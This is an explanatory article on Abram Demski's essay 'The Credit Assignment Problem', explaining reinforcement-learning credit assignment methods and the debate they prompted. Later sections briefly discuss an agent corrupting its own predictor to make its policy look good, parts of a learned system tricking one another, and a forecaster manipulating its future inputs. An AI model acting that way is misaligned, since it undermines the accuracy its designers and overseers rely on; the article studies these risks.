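# Abram Demski's "The Credit Assignment Problem" and its reassessment in the LessWrong 2019 Review

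## What the essay means by credit assignment

*The Credit Assignment Problem* is an essay by Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, about how a learner turns feedback into a better strategy. Demski published it on 8 November 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists. Demski tentatively argues that learning to act needs some model of which actions lead to which rewards, even in methods that researchers call "model-free". LessWrong users later reassessed the essay in the site's 2019 Review, in which they nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from that year.

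Demski worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. He and Scott Garrabrant had written *Embedded Agency* (2019), about agents that are part of the world they reason about and are made of parts that can work against each other. The profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his specialty as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what rational agency is.

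The essay's stated aim was to explain partial agency, which means optimising only some of the effects of one's outputs. For example, a forecaster might change beliefs to fit the world but never change the world to fit the beliefs. Demski had introduced the idea on 27 September 2019 in *Partial Agency*, and the essay is the fifth of six posts in his sequence of the same name. He had found the point hard to convey, so *The Credit Assignment Problem* takes "the long route" to it, through credit assignment. He labels the essay "slightly crazy". He has since revised the text, and the definition and history below come from the revised version now online.

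### The definition

Demski defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". You have a task and use a strategy made of interacting pieces, such as a set of rules, a set of people or a neural network. You receive feedback about how well you are doing and want to use it to adjust the strategy.

For example, in a firm of two hundred people whose profit fell this year, the people and their jobs are the pieces of the strategy, the profit figure is the feedback, and the adjustment is a decision about whom to promote, retrain or dismiss. The firm has to judge all two hundred people by that one figure. But an excellent salesperson may have had a poor product to sell, and in a recession profit can fall even though everybody did better work than the year before.

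Demski defines credit assignment so broadly that he finds it in elections, courts, evolution and the updating of beliefs. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something narrower. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and treat it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They distinguish this temporal problem of identifying which of many past decisions contributed to a result from the structural problem of identifying which internal parts of the network did. Demski's definition covers both, and his history of the field moves between them.

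In reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, a program acts, observes what happens, and from time to time receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, or "strategy" in the essay. The program tries to find a policy that gets as much total reward as possible. An episode is a stretch of time whose rewards are assumed to depend only on actions taken within it. A game of chess is the standard example, since a blunder in one game doesn't affect the rewards in the next.

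Demski uses "model" to mean any learned or built-in assumption about which actions lead to which rewards. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, an explicit prediction of how the environment will respond to an action. By Demski's definition, even the assumption that chess games are separate is a small model.

The last pair of terms is offline and online learning. A designer who lets a thousand versions of a chess program play ten thousand practice games each, and keeps the version with the best score, is learning offline. Bad games during training do no harm. An animal learns online, from one continuous stream of experience. It cannot go back, and every mistake harms it in some way. Demski notes in *Selection vs Control*, an earlier post he lists as background to the sequence, that his sense of "online" differs slightly from the common one. He also observes that researchers devised reinforcement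 learning for situations like the animal's but now mostly use it in situations like the designer's.

### Rules that pay one another

Demski's historical example is learning classifier systems, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s. Larry Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes them as collections of rules of the form "if this condition holds, then do or assert that". A genetic algorithm, Holland's better-known invention, breeds new rules from successful old ones. This requires identifying the successful rules, but the system receives reward only after many rules have fired.

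Holland and Judith Reitman built the first working system, CS-1, in 1978. It kept a list of every rule that had acted since the last reward, and adjusted them all when the next one came. In 1980 Holland replaced this with the bucket brigade, which he named after the lines of people who pass water to a fire. Each rule now carries a single number, its strength, which works like money. Rules whose conditions match the situation bid for the right to act, and as Bull gives the formula,

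bid = β × specificity × strength,

where β is a constant well below one and specificity is the share of the rule's condition that is not a wildcard. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that won on the step before. The outside reward goes to the rule that produced the last output. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, an earlier introduction, reports Holland's own comparison: each rule is a middleman in a commercial chain, who buys from one neighbour and sells to the next.

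In an invented example of the mechanism, a robot arm has three rules. Rule A lowers the arm when a part is in view. Rule B closes the gripper when the arm is down, and posts the internal message "gripped". Rule C lifts the arm when that message is present. Lifting a part earns a reward of 50. Every rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength.

On the first run each rule bids 10. A's bid goes to no one, since no rule came before it. B's bid goes to A and C's goes to B, so A and B end where they began. C collects the 50 and ends with 140. On the second run C bids 14, so B gains 4. On the third run B bids slightly more than before, so A gains a little too.

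| After run | A (lower) | B (grip) | C (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the long run every rule pays 50 and receives 50, and A is worth as much as C even though it never receives the reward directly. Holland wanted this result because it gives credit to rules that only set up later ones.

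Now add a fourth rule, P, which also responds to the lowered arm and posts "gripped", but moves nothing. C would have fired on B's message alone, but the bucket brigade divides C's payment equally among the rules that won on the previous step, so B and P get 25 each. If P starts with a strength of 100, it pays 10 and receives 25 on its first run, while B pays 50 and receives 25. Both strengths settle at 250. The genetic algorithm is then as likely to copy P as B. With nine copies of P in the system, C's 50 is split ten ways, and B's strength sinks towards 50, half of what it started with. Weak rules bid low and are likely to be deleted. Once B is gone, the gripper stays open, C lifts an empty arm, and the reward stops.

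Demski calls such rules parasites because they gain wealth "by activating useful procedures without really contributing anything". C can't choose which rules to pay, because it is a small piece of a program with one condition and one action, and working out which rules deserve payment is about as hard as the problem the whole system is meant to solve. The system therefore needs a fixed payment rule, which parasites can exploit.

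According to Demski, this difficulty split the field. Holland's approach, which assigns credit to single rules, became the "Michigan style". In the "Pittsburgh style", whole sets of rules compete, and each set is kept or discarded according to its total score. A set that contains P in place of B never lifts a part and dies out, with no payments needed. The drawbacks are that each trial yields only one score for the entire set, which doesn't show which rule to change, and that the system no longer learns while doing its job. Demski compares the Michigan style to a firm that promotes and dismisses its staff, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who choose between firms.

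Bull's dates don't fit this story well. He credits the Pittsburgh style to work by Smith in 1980, the year Holland described the bucket brigade, so the split between the two camps can hardly have come from long experience with parasites. (Demski gives the name as Stephanie Smith, but Stephen F. Smith wrote the 1980 thesis.) Bull also has another explanation for the disappointing performance of Holland's standard system. CS-1 had favoured rules that predicted their reward accurately, whereas the bucket brigade favoured rules that earned well on average, which weakened the pressure for consistent behaviour. Stewart Wilson returned to accuracy in 1995 with his XCS system, and interest in the Michigan line revived. The *Special Issue on the ‘30th Anniversary of XCS’* shows that this interest has lasted.

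So the essay's history is doubtful, but the parasite problem does not depend on the dates. A method that assigns credit based only on which rules were active a moment earlier does not distinguish rules that contributed from rules that were merely active.

### Backpropagation, Q-learning and the missing function

Demski argues that two later inventions made the dispute between the Michigan and Pittsburgh approaches obsolete. One is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how bad the output is. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It combines a global score, as in Pittsburgh, with local credit, as in Michigan. A part of the network in P's position, where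 small changes don't affect the output, has a derivative of zero and gets no credit.

Demski is only half right to call backpropagation "essentially the correct version" of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Holland's system passes credit backwards through time, from a later action to an earlier one, whereas basic backpropagation passes it backwards through the parts of a single calculation. Bull, following the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, classes Holland's system as a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate moves towards the next one. The robot arm example is consistent with this. B's strength changes on each run by a tenth of the difference between C's strength and its own: 100 + 0.1 × (140 − 100) = 104.

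Q-learning, the other invention on Demski's list, belongs to that same family, and Chris Watkins introduced it in 1989. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here β sets the size of the correction, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation. In Demski's example of the difficulty, a critical action at time 12 brings a reward at time 32. A learner with good estimates can judge the action at time 13, by whether the new situation looks better than expected, instead of waiting for the reward.

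With both inventions, Demski can explain what was wrong with the old dispute. It conflated two independent questions: whether credit goes to parts or to wholes, and whether learning happens online or offline. An online learner, for example, can give credit to parts.

Backpropagation needs a loss to work back from, however, and an online learner has trouble getting one. Offline, one can run a complete policy and add up its rewards. Doing this for every policy gives a function from policies to scores, which any search method can optimize. An online learner has no such function. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski contrasts a search program, which can try any candidate and get a score for it, with a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path and gets no information about how the others would have ended.

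One commenter proposed rerunning a group's decision without each contributor in turn, and crediting each according to how much worse the result gets. This is close to the Shapley value from game theory, which averages such differences over all the orders in which contributors might join. The method would give P no credit, since the arm lifts just as many parts without it. But a reply in the Alignment Forum thread said that an online learner cannot rerun anything "because you need a model in order to rerun". The same reply distinguished assigning credit in detail, which backpropagation does, from having any notion of credit at all, which comes from the loss function.

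Q-learning supplies what Demski describes as the equivalent of a fitness function for online problems. The learner optimizes its own estimates of future reward in place of a true score. Demski names one of the assumptions this requires, which is that the learner can observe the full state of its environment. If a robot's camera image looks the same whether a part is gripped or lying loose between the fingers, both situations share one estimate, and credit goes to the wrong action.

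A firm assigns credit in much the same way. Its managers interpret profits using a rough understanding of how product quality affects sales and which costs come from which part of the production line. They can even decide to ignore a bad year if the whole economy had one. This understanding is a model in Demski's sense, and all of it could be wrong. Demski wants to assume as little as possible, which raises the question of whether a learner can assign credit without any model.

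## Does model-free learning need a model?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski examines several methods that researchers call model-free and finds that almost all of them rely on an assumption that connects actions with rewards. The hard case is REINFORCE, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in the comments. Demski later added a passage on methods of this kind to the essay.

### Simulators, episodes and universal search

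A typical model-free program learns in a simulator. It plays a game thousands of times, adds up the scores and adjusts its policy, without predicting anything. Demski calls this "100% cheating" because it only works if someone has already built a good model of the environment for the program to practise in.

The method doesn't strictly need a simulator, since an engineer could put a real part back on the table after each attempt by a robot arm. But it does need episodes, and an animal can't divide its life into them. Demski also argues that a lifetime isn't an episode for evolution, because parents and grandparents affect how well their descendants reproduce.

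Demski then discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable model of its environment and plans with the ones that fit its experience. It does not need episodes, but it assumes that some computable model is correct.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, tried to match AIXI without a model. They assume that the best policy, rather than the environment, is computable. Their algorithm, ODPS, works through a numbered list of all programs that could serve as policies. In each round it tries more programs, gives each more computing time, and averages each one's score over more trials. It then uses the best program for a while before the next round. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average score approaches that of the best computable policy.

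Demski calls the algorithm "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI. In the paper's test, a maze of 49 states, the learner sees one bit at each step and its moves go the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. Each round adds ten policies to the search. The best policy is number 128 on the list, so the learner can't find it before round 13, regardless of what it might have learned from the failures of the other 127.

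According to Demski, ODPS makes its episodes longer and longer until they hardly affect one another. He says this relies on ergodicity, roughly the property that an environment keeps returning to the same situations, so that early actions eventually stop having an effect. He is wrong about the algorithm, which increases the number of episodes and not their length. The length depends on the task, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber consider only tasks whose episodes end by themselves after a finite time on average. They equate this condition with ergodicity, so Demski is right about the assumption. But because ODPS needs episodes that end by themselves, it is even less suited to an animal's situation than he suggests.

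### A learner that undoes its own changes

Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) does not divide learning into episodes. The program runs continuously and occasionally changes the probabilities of its own future actions, saving the old ones. As Demski describes the rule, the program compares its average reward since the change with its average over the whole run, and restores the old probabilities if the recent average is worse. Demski considers this real progress. The method assumes only that the environment rewards good policies reliably enough for them to survive this evaluation.

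His counterexample is to take any environment and subtract the time t from the reward. Suppose the learner would earn c − t at time t, and a change at time s adds d to every later reward. At time T, the two averages are approximately:

- since the change: c + d − (s + T)/2
- over the whole life: c − T/2 + d(T − s)/T

The average since the change is higher only if d > T/2. The required improvement doesn't depend on when the change happened, but it keeps growing with the learner's age.

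For example, let c be 0 and let a change at time 10 add 10 per step. At time 16, the average since the change is −3 and the lifetime average is −4.25, so the learner keeps the change. At time 20, both averages are −5. After that, the average since the change is lower than the lifetime average, so the learner discards the change even though it still adds 10 per step. Only a change that reversed the decline would last. Demski says AIXI would have no trouble here. A learner with a model could work out that the subtraction is the same whatever it does.

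Schmidhuber's actual rule is slightly different. His program compares the average since the latest change with the average since the previous surviving change, and uses the lifetime average only if no earlier change survives. It repeats this test after every instruction except during a change, so it can delay a test by prolonging the change. With this rule, d must exceed half the time since the previous surviving change. This requirement is easier to meet at first but still grows without limit, so the counterexample also works against the real algorithm.

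In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) explicitly assume that changes that have passed every test so far "will remain useful". Demski's environment violates this assumption because the usefulness of a change, as the program measures it, fades over time.

### Critics and REINFORCE

Actor-critic methods are closer to what practitioners use, and some of them don't need episodes. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of total future reward. Suppose the critic's estimate is 50 before an action and 60 after it, with no reward in between. Ignoring discounting, the learner gives the action a credit of 10 without waiting for the reward. Researchers call the method model-free because it doesn't predict what the learner will see next. But the critic predicts rewards,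 so it is a model in Demski's sense.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, has no critic. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give the derivation. Let a policy with parameters θ produce outcome x with probability q(x), and let x earn the reward r(x). The expected reward is Σ q(x) r(x). Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises it fastest, is

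Σ r(x) ∇q(x) = Σ q(x) · r(x) · ∇q(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over outcomes the policy produces, so the learner can estimate it by acting and recording r(x) · ∇q(x)/q(x), which equals r(x) ∇log q(x).

If an outcome is a whole series of actions, its probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. The learner needs to know only its own probabilities. After taking action a and receiving total reward R, it makes the update

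θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a),

where α is a small step size and π(a) is the probability with which the policy chose a.

Take a learner with two actions, A, which pays 100, and B, which pays 90. A single parameter θ sets the probability of A as p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and p is one half at the start. Then ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. Leaving out α, the updates are:

| Action | Reward | Update | Update with a baseline of 95 |
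|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +50 | +2.5 |
| B | 90 | −45 | +2.5 |
| Average | 95 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The expected reward is 90 + 10p, and its true gradient is 10p(1 − p) = 2.5. The learner's average update equals this gradient, even though the learner makes B more likely every time it tries B.

Individual updates are noisy. Each one typically differs from the average by 47.5, so the learner needs about 361 tries before the error in its estimate shrinks to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the average reward of 95 as a baseline removes the noise completely in this example, since both actions then give an update of +2.5. A baseline is a simple value estimate, but the average direction doesn't depend on it. Subtracting any constant from the rewards leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to one.

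### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Demski had written that evolution learns a policy directly, because reproductive success shows which genomes are better, and that designers of AI systems can't do the same. Shah began his comment by asking why they couldn't, given a good reward function, since evolution doesn't assign credit to single actions either. He added that REINFORCE was surely "one-level learning", meaning it learns to act without a separate process that learns to predict. In his view, adding a critic only reduced the number of tries REINFORCE needed.

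Demski replied that evolution gets a result for many genomes in every generation. To match this, a learner would have to try several actions at each step and see what reward each one got, which takes a model, just as the reruns for a Shapley value do. His answer on REINFORCE was "No, definitely not, unless I'm missing something big." He quoted Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which the method updates only after an episode ends, so it never learns if the episode never ends.

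Shah then suggested a version without episodes. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner strengthens all its past actions, with a weight that decays with the age of the action. He expected this to "somewhat work", but thought that one couldn't prove anything interesting about it, or about actor-critic methods without episodes. He stressed that he wasn't confident about any of this. Demski first responded that the decaying weight is itself a fixed model, in which actions matter most for the rewards that come soon after them.

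Shah said he had read the essay as claiming that a one-level learner can never succeed, whereas Demski now seemed to claim only that two-level learners do better. Demski said this wasn't what he had meant, but on reflection he thought Shah was right. A punishment that the learner can't avoid will count against whatever actions came before it, but those actions will also get undeserved rewards at other times, and the errors should average out. The weight could then express how much the learner values distant rewards, without assuming anything about the world. On this reading, REINFORCE solves credit assignment "w/o restrictive modeling assumptions". Demski called it "a plausible counterexample", but added that it might still depend on something like ergodicity.

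Demski concedes less in the revised essay. He accepts that a learner can credit each reward to all earlier actions and do without a baseline. He compares this to a firm that earns 100K and pays its chief executive a fraction of that without knowing whether the executive deserves it. The incentives are right, and the mistakes are noise. But the noise cancels out only if the learner gets into the same situation repeatedly, so the method looks to him "just as reliant on the ergodicity assumption" as ODPS. He isn't sure of this, and asks readers who know the field to correct him.

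### What the convergence proofs require

Shah was too pessimistic about proofs. Baxter and Bartlett had analysed almost exactly his algorithm eighteen years earlier. Their learner keeps a running trace of its past actions,

z ← βz + ∇log π(a),

and multiplies it by each reward as it arrives to estimate the gradient. An action k steps back has the weight β^k. In Demski's example of a critical action at time 12 and a reward at time 32, the action gets 12 per cent of full credit if β is 0.9, and 82 per cent if β is 0.99.

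Baxter and Bartlett prove that the estimate converges over one unbroken stream of experience, and that its limit approaches the true gradient of the average reward as β approaches 1. The learner needs no episodes and doesn't have to observe the full state. They assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, and probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. They also assume that under every policy the learner could adopt, the share of time it spends in each state converges to the same values wherever it starts. This last assumption is close to what Demski guessed, but the proof doesn't show that every such method needs it.

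Otherwise, learning can fail, as when a learner must choose once in its life between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 2 per step, and the other to a room that gives 1. Averaged over many lives, the learner's updates favour the better door. But it has only one life, and the rewards reinforce whichever door it takes, even though it will never face that choice again.

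The estimate is good if 1/(1 − β) exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the environment. In *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001) state that the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by 1 − β, and the variance to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts the bias to a tenth and makes the variance a hundred times larger.

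Demski's first response to Shah, that the decaying weight is a fixed model, was better than his later one. Baxter and Bartlett show that the estimate omits part of how a policy change affects which states the learner visits, so the learner doesn't follow the gradient of its expected discounted reward. The weight is an approximation that works when the effects of actions fade quickly, and someone has to choose β to suit the environment.

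Demski goes too far, however, when he argues that real mixing times are so long that the universe would reach its heat death before the method converged. If a robot's actions and rewards involve only the parts on a conveyor belt, the proof can apply to the belt, whatever the rest of the universe is doing. (Treating the belt as separate is of course another model in his sense.)

Later papers continue to use this method. *Incremental Policy Gradients for Online Reinforcement Learning Control* describes an update that doesn't wait for the end of an episode or learn a critic. *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024) still relies on ergodicity to guarantee a finite mixing time.

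### Which version of the claim holds

Demski titles this part of the essay "Model-Free Learning Requires Models". This could mean that nothing learns without a model, that nothing learns efficiently without one, or that nothing learns without some assumption about its environment.

The claim that learning requires a model is false in the ordinary sense of "model". REINFORCE with decaying weights predicts neither observations nor rewards, yet it finds the direction of improvement in a large class of environments. The claim is true in Demski's broad sense, but only because he would count the choice of β as a model, and it then means only that every learner assumes something.

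The claim about efficiency has more support. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO, a standard actor-critic method, with several critic-free methods on five control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid. Each method trained for a million steps, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. PPO did much better on every task except balancing the pole. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was the only task whose episodes can't end early. None of the critic-free methods learned it until the researchers gave less weight to distant rewards. The comparison isn't quite clean, because only PPO discounted distant rewards from the start.

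GRPO, one of the critic-free methods, was developed for training language models and works well there. The trainer has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the scores. If one answer out of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, GRPO subtracts the average of 0.25 from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of 0.43. Every token, or word fragment, in the correct answer then gets a credit of +1.73, and every token in the wrong answers gets −0.58.

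This success is weak evidence against Demski's argument. A trainer who can repeat a prompt can compare the rewards for several different answers, which his online learner cannot do. The language model has also learned to predict text before it receives any reward.

Credit assignment gets harder when language models work as agents over many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject, notes that even a single chain of reasoning can run to more than 30,000 tokens, often with a reward only for the final outcome. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that PPO critics, tested on simulated household tasks and online shopping, got worse at telling which of two actions was better the further the agent was from the end of the task. At the greatest distances they did little better than chance. A learned predictor such as a critic helps only if its predictions are good, and good predictions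 are hard to learn on long tasks, where a critic ought to be most useful.

Researchers disagree about what follows from this. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) attributes the problem at least partly to how these critics are designed and argues that better ones could still help. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that critic-free training has always involved value estimates, because backpropagation carries a similar signal through the network. If that is right, GRPO's success is even weaker evidence that learners can do without predictions.

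The safest of the claims is that nothing learns without some assumption, and Schmidhuber opened his 1994 report with it. Almost all possible data are irregular, so in general what a learner has seen gives no clue to what it will see next. He writes that perhaps you will be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago. No learner, with or without a model, could discover the reason from that one experience. But this limit applies to learning to predict as much as to learning to act, so it can't explain why learning to act should be harder.

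## Why learning to act may need a separate predictor

Demski's explanation of why learning to act is harder concerns the feedback that a learner gets. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* he calls the difference the gradient gap, and he warns that this is the "crazier part" of the essay, "all intuitive/conjectural". The argument goes as follows:

- To learn, a learner needs an update, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
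- Feedback on a prediction supplies this direction, because the learner can move its prediction towards what it saw.
- Feedback on an action doesn't supply it, because the learner doesn't know which actions led to the reward or what other actions would have earned.
- So learning to act has to get its updates from something that already has them. The learner first learns to predict rewards, and then uses the predictions to train its policy.

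### The forecaster and the firm

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, and it rains. Under log loss the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If we write the forecast as p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the logit, the slope of the penalty with respect to x is −(1 − p). A correction of step size one moves the logit by +0.3, from 0.85 to 1.15, and the next forecast in the same conditions is 0.76. On a dry day the logit would have moved by −0.7 and the forecast dropped to 0.54. The forecaster can also score forecasts it didn't make. On the rainy day, a forecast of 0.9 would have received a penalty of only 0.11.

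Suppose a firm changes its supplier and earns 100,000. The change was good if the firm would have earned 80,000 with the old supplier, but bad if it would have earned 130,000. The firm sees only the 100,000. Even if it knew that the whole sum came from this one decision, it wouldn't know whether to make more decisions like it.

REINFORCE weakens this part of the argument because its errors cancel out over many tries. The gap remains for a single piece of feedback, but a learner that faces the same choice often enough can close it without a predictor.

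The forecaster can score the forecasts it didn't make only because its forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, a condition Demski doesn't spell out here. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, the prediction may cause a run on the bank, and nobody can see what would have happened after a different prediction.

Evolution avoids the gap because genomes that leave more offspring become more common, and that change is itself the update. A breeder can't rely on this, because breeders must decide which animals or programs reproduce. An animal can't use it within its own lifetime either, because evolution's update consists of some animals dying and others reproducing. If Demski is right, evolution has to produce animals with two levels of learning for them to learn during their lives. He thinks the same is true of markets and firms.

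### The protected predictor

Demski calls a system "stratified" if it trains its policy on learned predictions. Actor-critic methods are the usual example. He accepts that such systems work, but finds it odd that learning to act would need two learning processes and couldn't use feedback on actions directly.

His more serious concern is that the predictor needs protection from the rewards. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, imagines a man called Ned who lacks this protection. After any bad event, Ned's whole brain adjusts to make such events less likely. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment makes him less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise the shape as a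 spider.

Protecting the predictor from rewards has a drawback, however. A learner with limited computing power should use it to predict what matters to its goals. A robot on a production line, for example, could predict where the parts will be or how the ceiling lights will flicker, and training its predictor only for accuracy wouldn't favor the parts. But if the robot's rewards can influence its predictor, they may corrupt it, just as parasitic rules corrupted Holland's bucket brigade.

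Demski makes a related complaint about AIXI and about a decision theory based on logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, using a market in which programs bet on them. The decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the market. In both theories, the agent learns only its beliefs, and a fixed rule uses them to choose actions. Demski objects that little can be proved in favour of the resulting policies except that they are optimal according to the agent's own beliefs, which he calls "a fairly trivial statement".

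*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives an example of how little this guarantees. An agent can take an option worth 5 or one worth 10, but wrongly believes the second is worth −10. It always takes the 5, so it never discovers its error. Its choice is optimal given its beliefs, and it will keep making the same mistake unless something forces it to explore.

He contrasts this with classical decision theory, where the complete class theorem derives probabilities from a willingness to accept any change that helps in some cases and harms in none. There, the need for beliefs follows from wanting good results. In machine learning, the learner needs beliefs before it can pursue good results, and it can then justify those beliefs only by relying on them.

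### Whether such an agent would tile

The remaining complaint is about agents that can redesign themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent maintains them over time. For example, an agent that tiles would endorse a successor built like itself. Earlier research studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and ran into Löb's theorem, which says that a consistent proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. These agents therefore can't generally trust a successor that uses the same proof system. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

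Demski raises a different worry in the 2019 essay. A two-level learner chooses its actions to maximise utility and its beliefs to maximise accuracy, which Demski describes as "two different consequentialist agents" rather than one. An agent that judged every part of itself by its usefulness might remove the barrier around its predictor, even though it needed that barrier to become an agent.

One commenter replied that a predictor isn't an agent. An ordinary sequence predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase its accuracy, rather than searching for the beliefs that would maximise it. Demski agreed and said he had over-dramatised the issue. In his restatement, an agent sits on top of machinery that follows a gradient towards accuracy and never plans ahead. The agent must not be able to manipulate this machinery freely, or it could distort the predictions to make its own policy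 look good.

The same commenter noted that people sometimes choose their reasoning steps the way they choose actions, such as when they try different ways to solve an integral. Demski thought that any highly capable agent would need this ability, and that the difficulty was allowing it without corruption. He suggested that humans may just limit the damage, because they can't fully choose what to believe.

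Another commenter compared beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that doesn't need to share its owner's goals. Accurate beliefs are useful, so people have no reason to remove the barrier. Demski largely agreed and added that the predictor will probably know what the policy is planning. As long as the hardware and inputs remain intact, a policy that relies on a logical inductor can't reliably fool it, because the inductor can predict the attempt and correct for it.

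This reply answers the objection that a two-level learner must reject its own design, but it doesn't show how goals could safely direct what the predictor works on. It also applies only to an agent that already understands why accurate beliefs help, and an agent still in training might not understand this.

### Byrnes on one process or two

Byrnes questioned whether there was a gap. He had been reading the philosopher Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, a book about predictive processing, the theory that the brain works mainly by predicting its inputs. On this view, the brain moves an arm by predicting how the arm will feel once it has moved, and the muscles then make the prediction true. Perception and action would then use the same machinery, which seemed to Byrnes to need only one update process.

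Demski agreed that predictive processing is at least an attempt to cross the gap, but felt that it "obscures the issue" more than it solves it. The theory turns action into a kind of prediction, whereas he had asked about turning prediction into a kind of action. He also suspected that the theory works only if the learner's hypotheses include a true one, an assumption he wants to avoid.

Byrnes then wrote a follow-up post on predictive coding, in which he describes the brain as running many small models at once. A model gains influence by predicting sensory input, by predicting signals such as hunger and pain, by fitting with established models, and by predicting a large reward. The most influential model determines both what the person believes and what they do.

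The part about reward creates a difficulty, which Byrnes illustrates with an unmarked gift box. If reward shapes predictions, a hungry person should expect to find food in it, and a person in a noisy room should expect earplugs. He answered that reward only breaks ties. Evidence normally settles what is in a box, but it can't settle whether you are about to stand up, because either prediction would come true if you made it. Reward can therefore choose between actions without distorting beliefs much. In later notes on the post, he said that the brain handles reward through a very different mechanism, and that the other three factors more or less have a veto.

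By the time of *Reward Is Not Enough*, he had accepted the split. He cites Demski's description of actor-critic learning and argues that much of the brain doesn't learn from the main reward signal, because doing so would lead to wishful thinking. Low-level sensory processing, for example, seems to learn purely by prediction. Some higher sensory areas seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, good or bad. This would let goals influence what the brain attends to without influencing what it concludes, which at least partly answers Demski's worry about keeping practical concerns out.

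Byrnes doesn't accept that such a system is unstable. He says he would happily own a copy of the chess program AlphaZero and wouldn't want to change its goal to match his own. This works because AlphaZero is not an arbitrarily powerful agent. He concedes that the parts of a divided system can start to trick or hack one another. He expects a dangerous period in training when the planning part is clever enough to undermine the others but doesn't yet endorse the design.

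### The myopia conjecture

In *Partial Agency*, Demski had asked why forecasting systems learn to fit the world but not to make it easier to forecast. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse, raising its loss by 0.1, and thereby make the next question easier, lowering its loss there by 1. The total loss would fall by 0.9. But training on the first question pushes the network away from the worse answer. Training on the next question strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it well, and these needn't be the parts that made it easy. The manipulation therefore tends to disappear.

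Shah suggested in the comments that this happens because training treats data points as independent. Demski at first agreed, but changed his mind because Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor inside AIXI, makes no such assumption and still doesn't reward manipulation. It raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted well, including those that had no part in making the data predictable.

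In another post in the sequence, Demski describes myopia as a refusal to make certain Pareto improvements, changes that increase some rewards and reduce none. He conjectures that no learning system can reliably teach an agent to make all of them. He also says this may be wrong, because an agent whose present and future choices conflict has an incentive to rebuild itself to be more consistent.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* offers an argument for the conjecture. If learning to act always requires a model, whether learned or hard-coded, and if models always bring some form of myopia, then no learning scheme rewards full agency. Demski adds that he isn't saying he believes this "with high probability".

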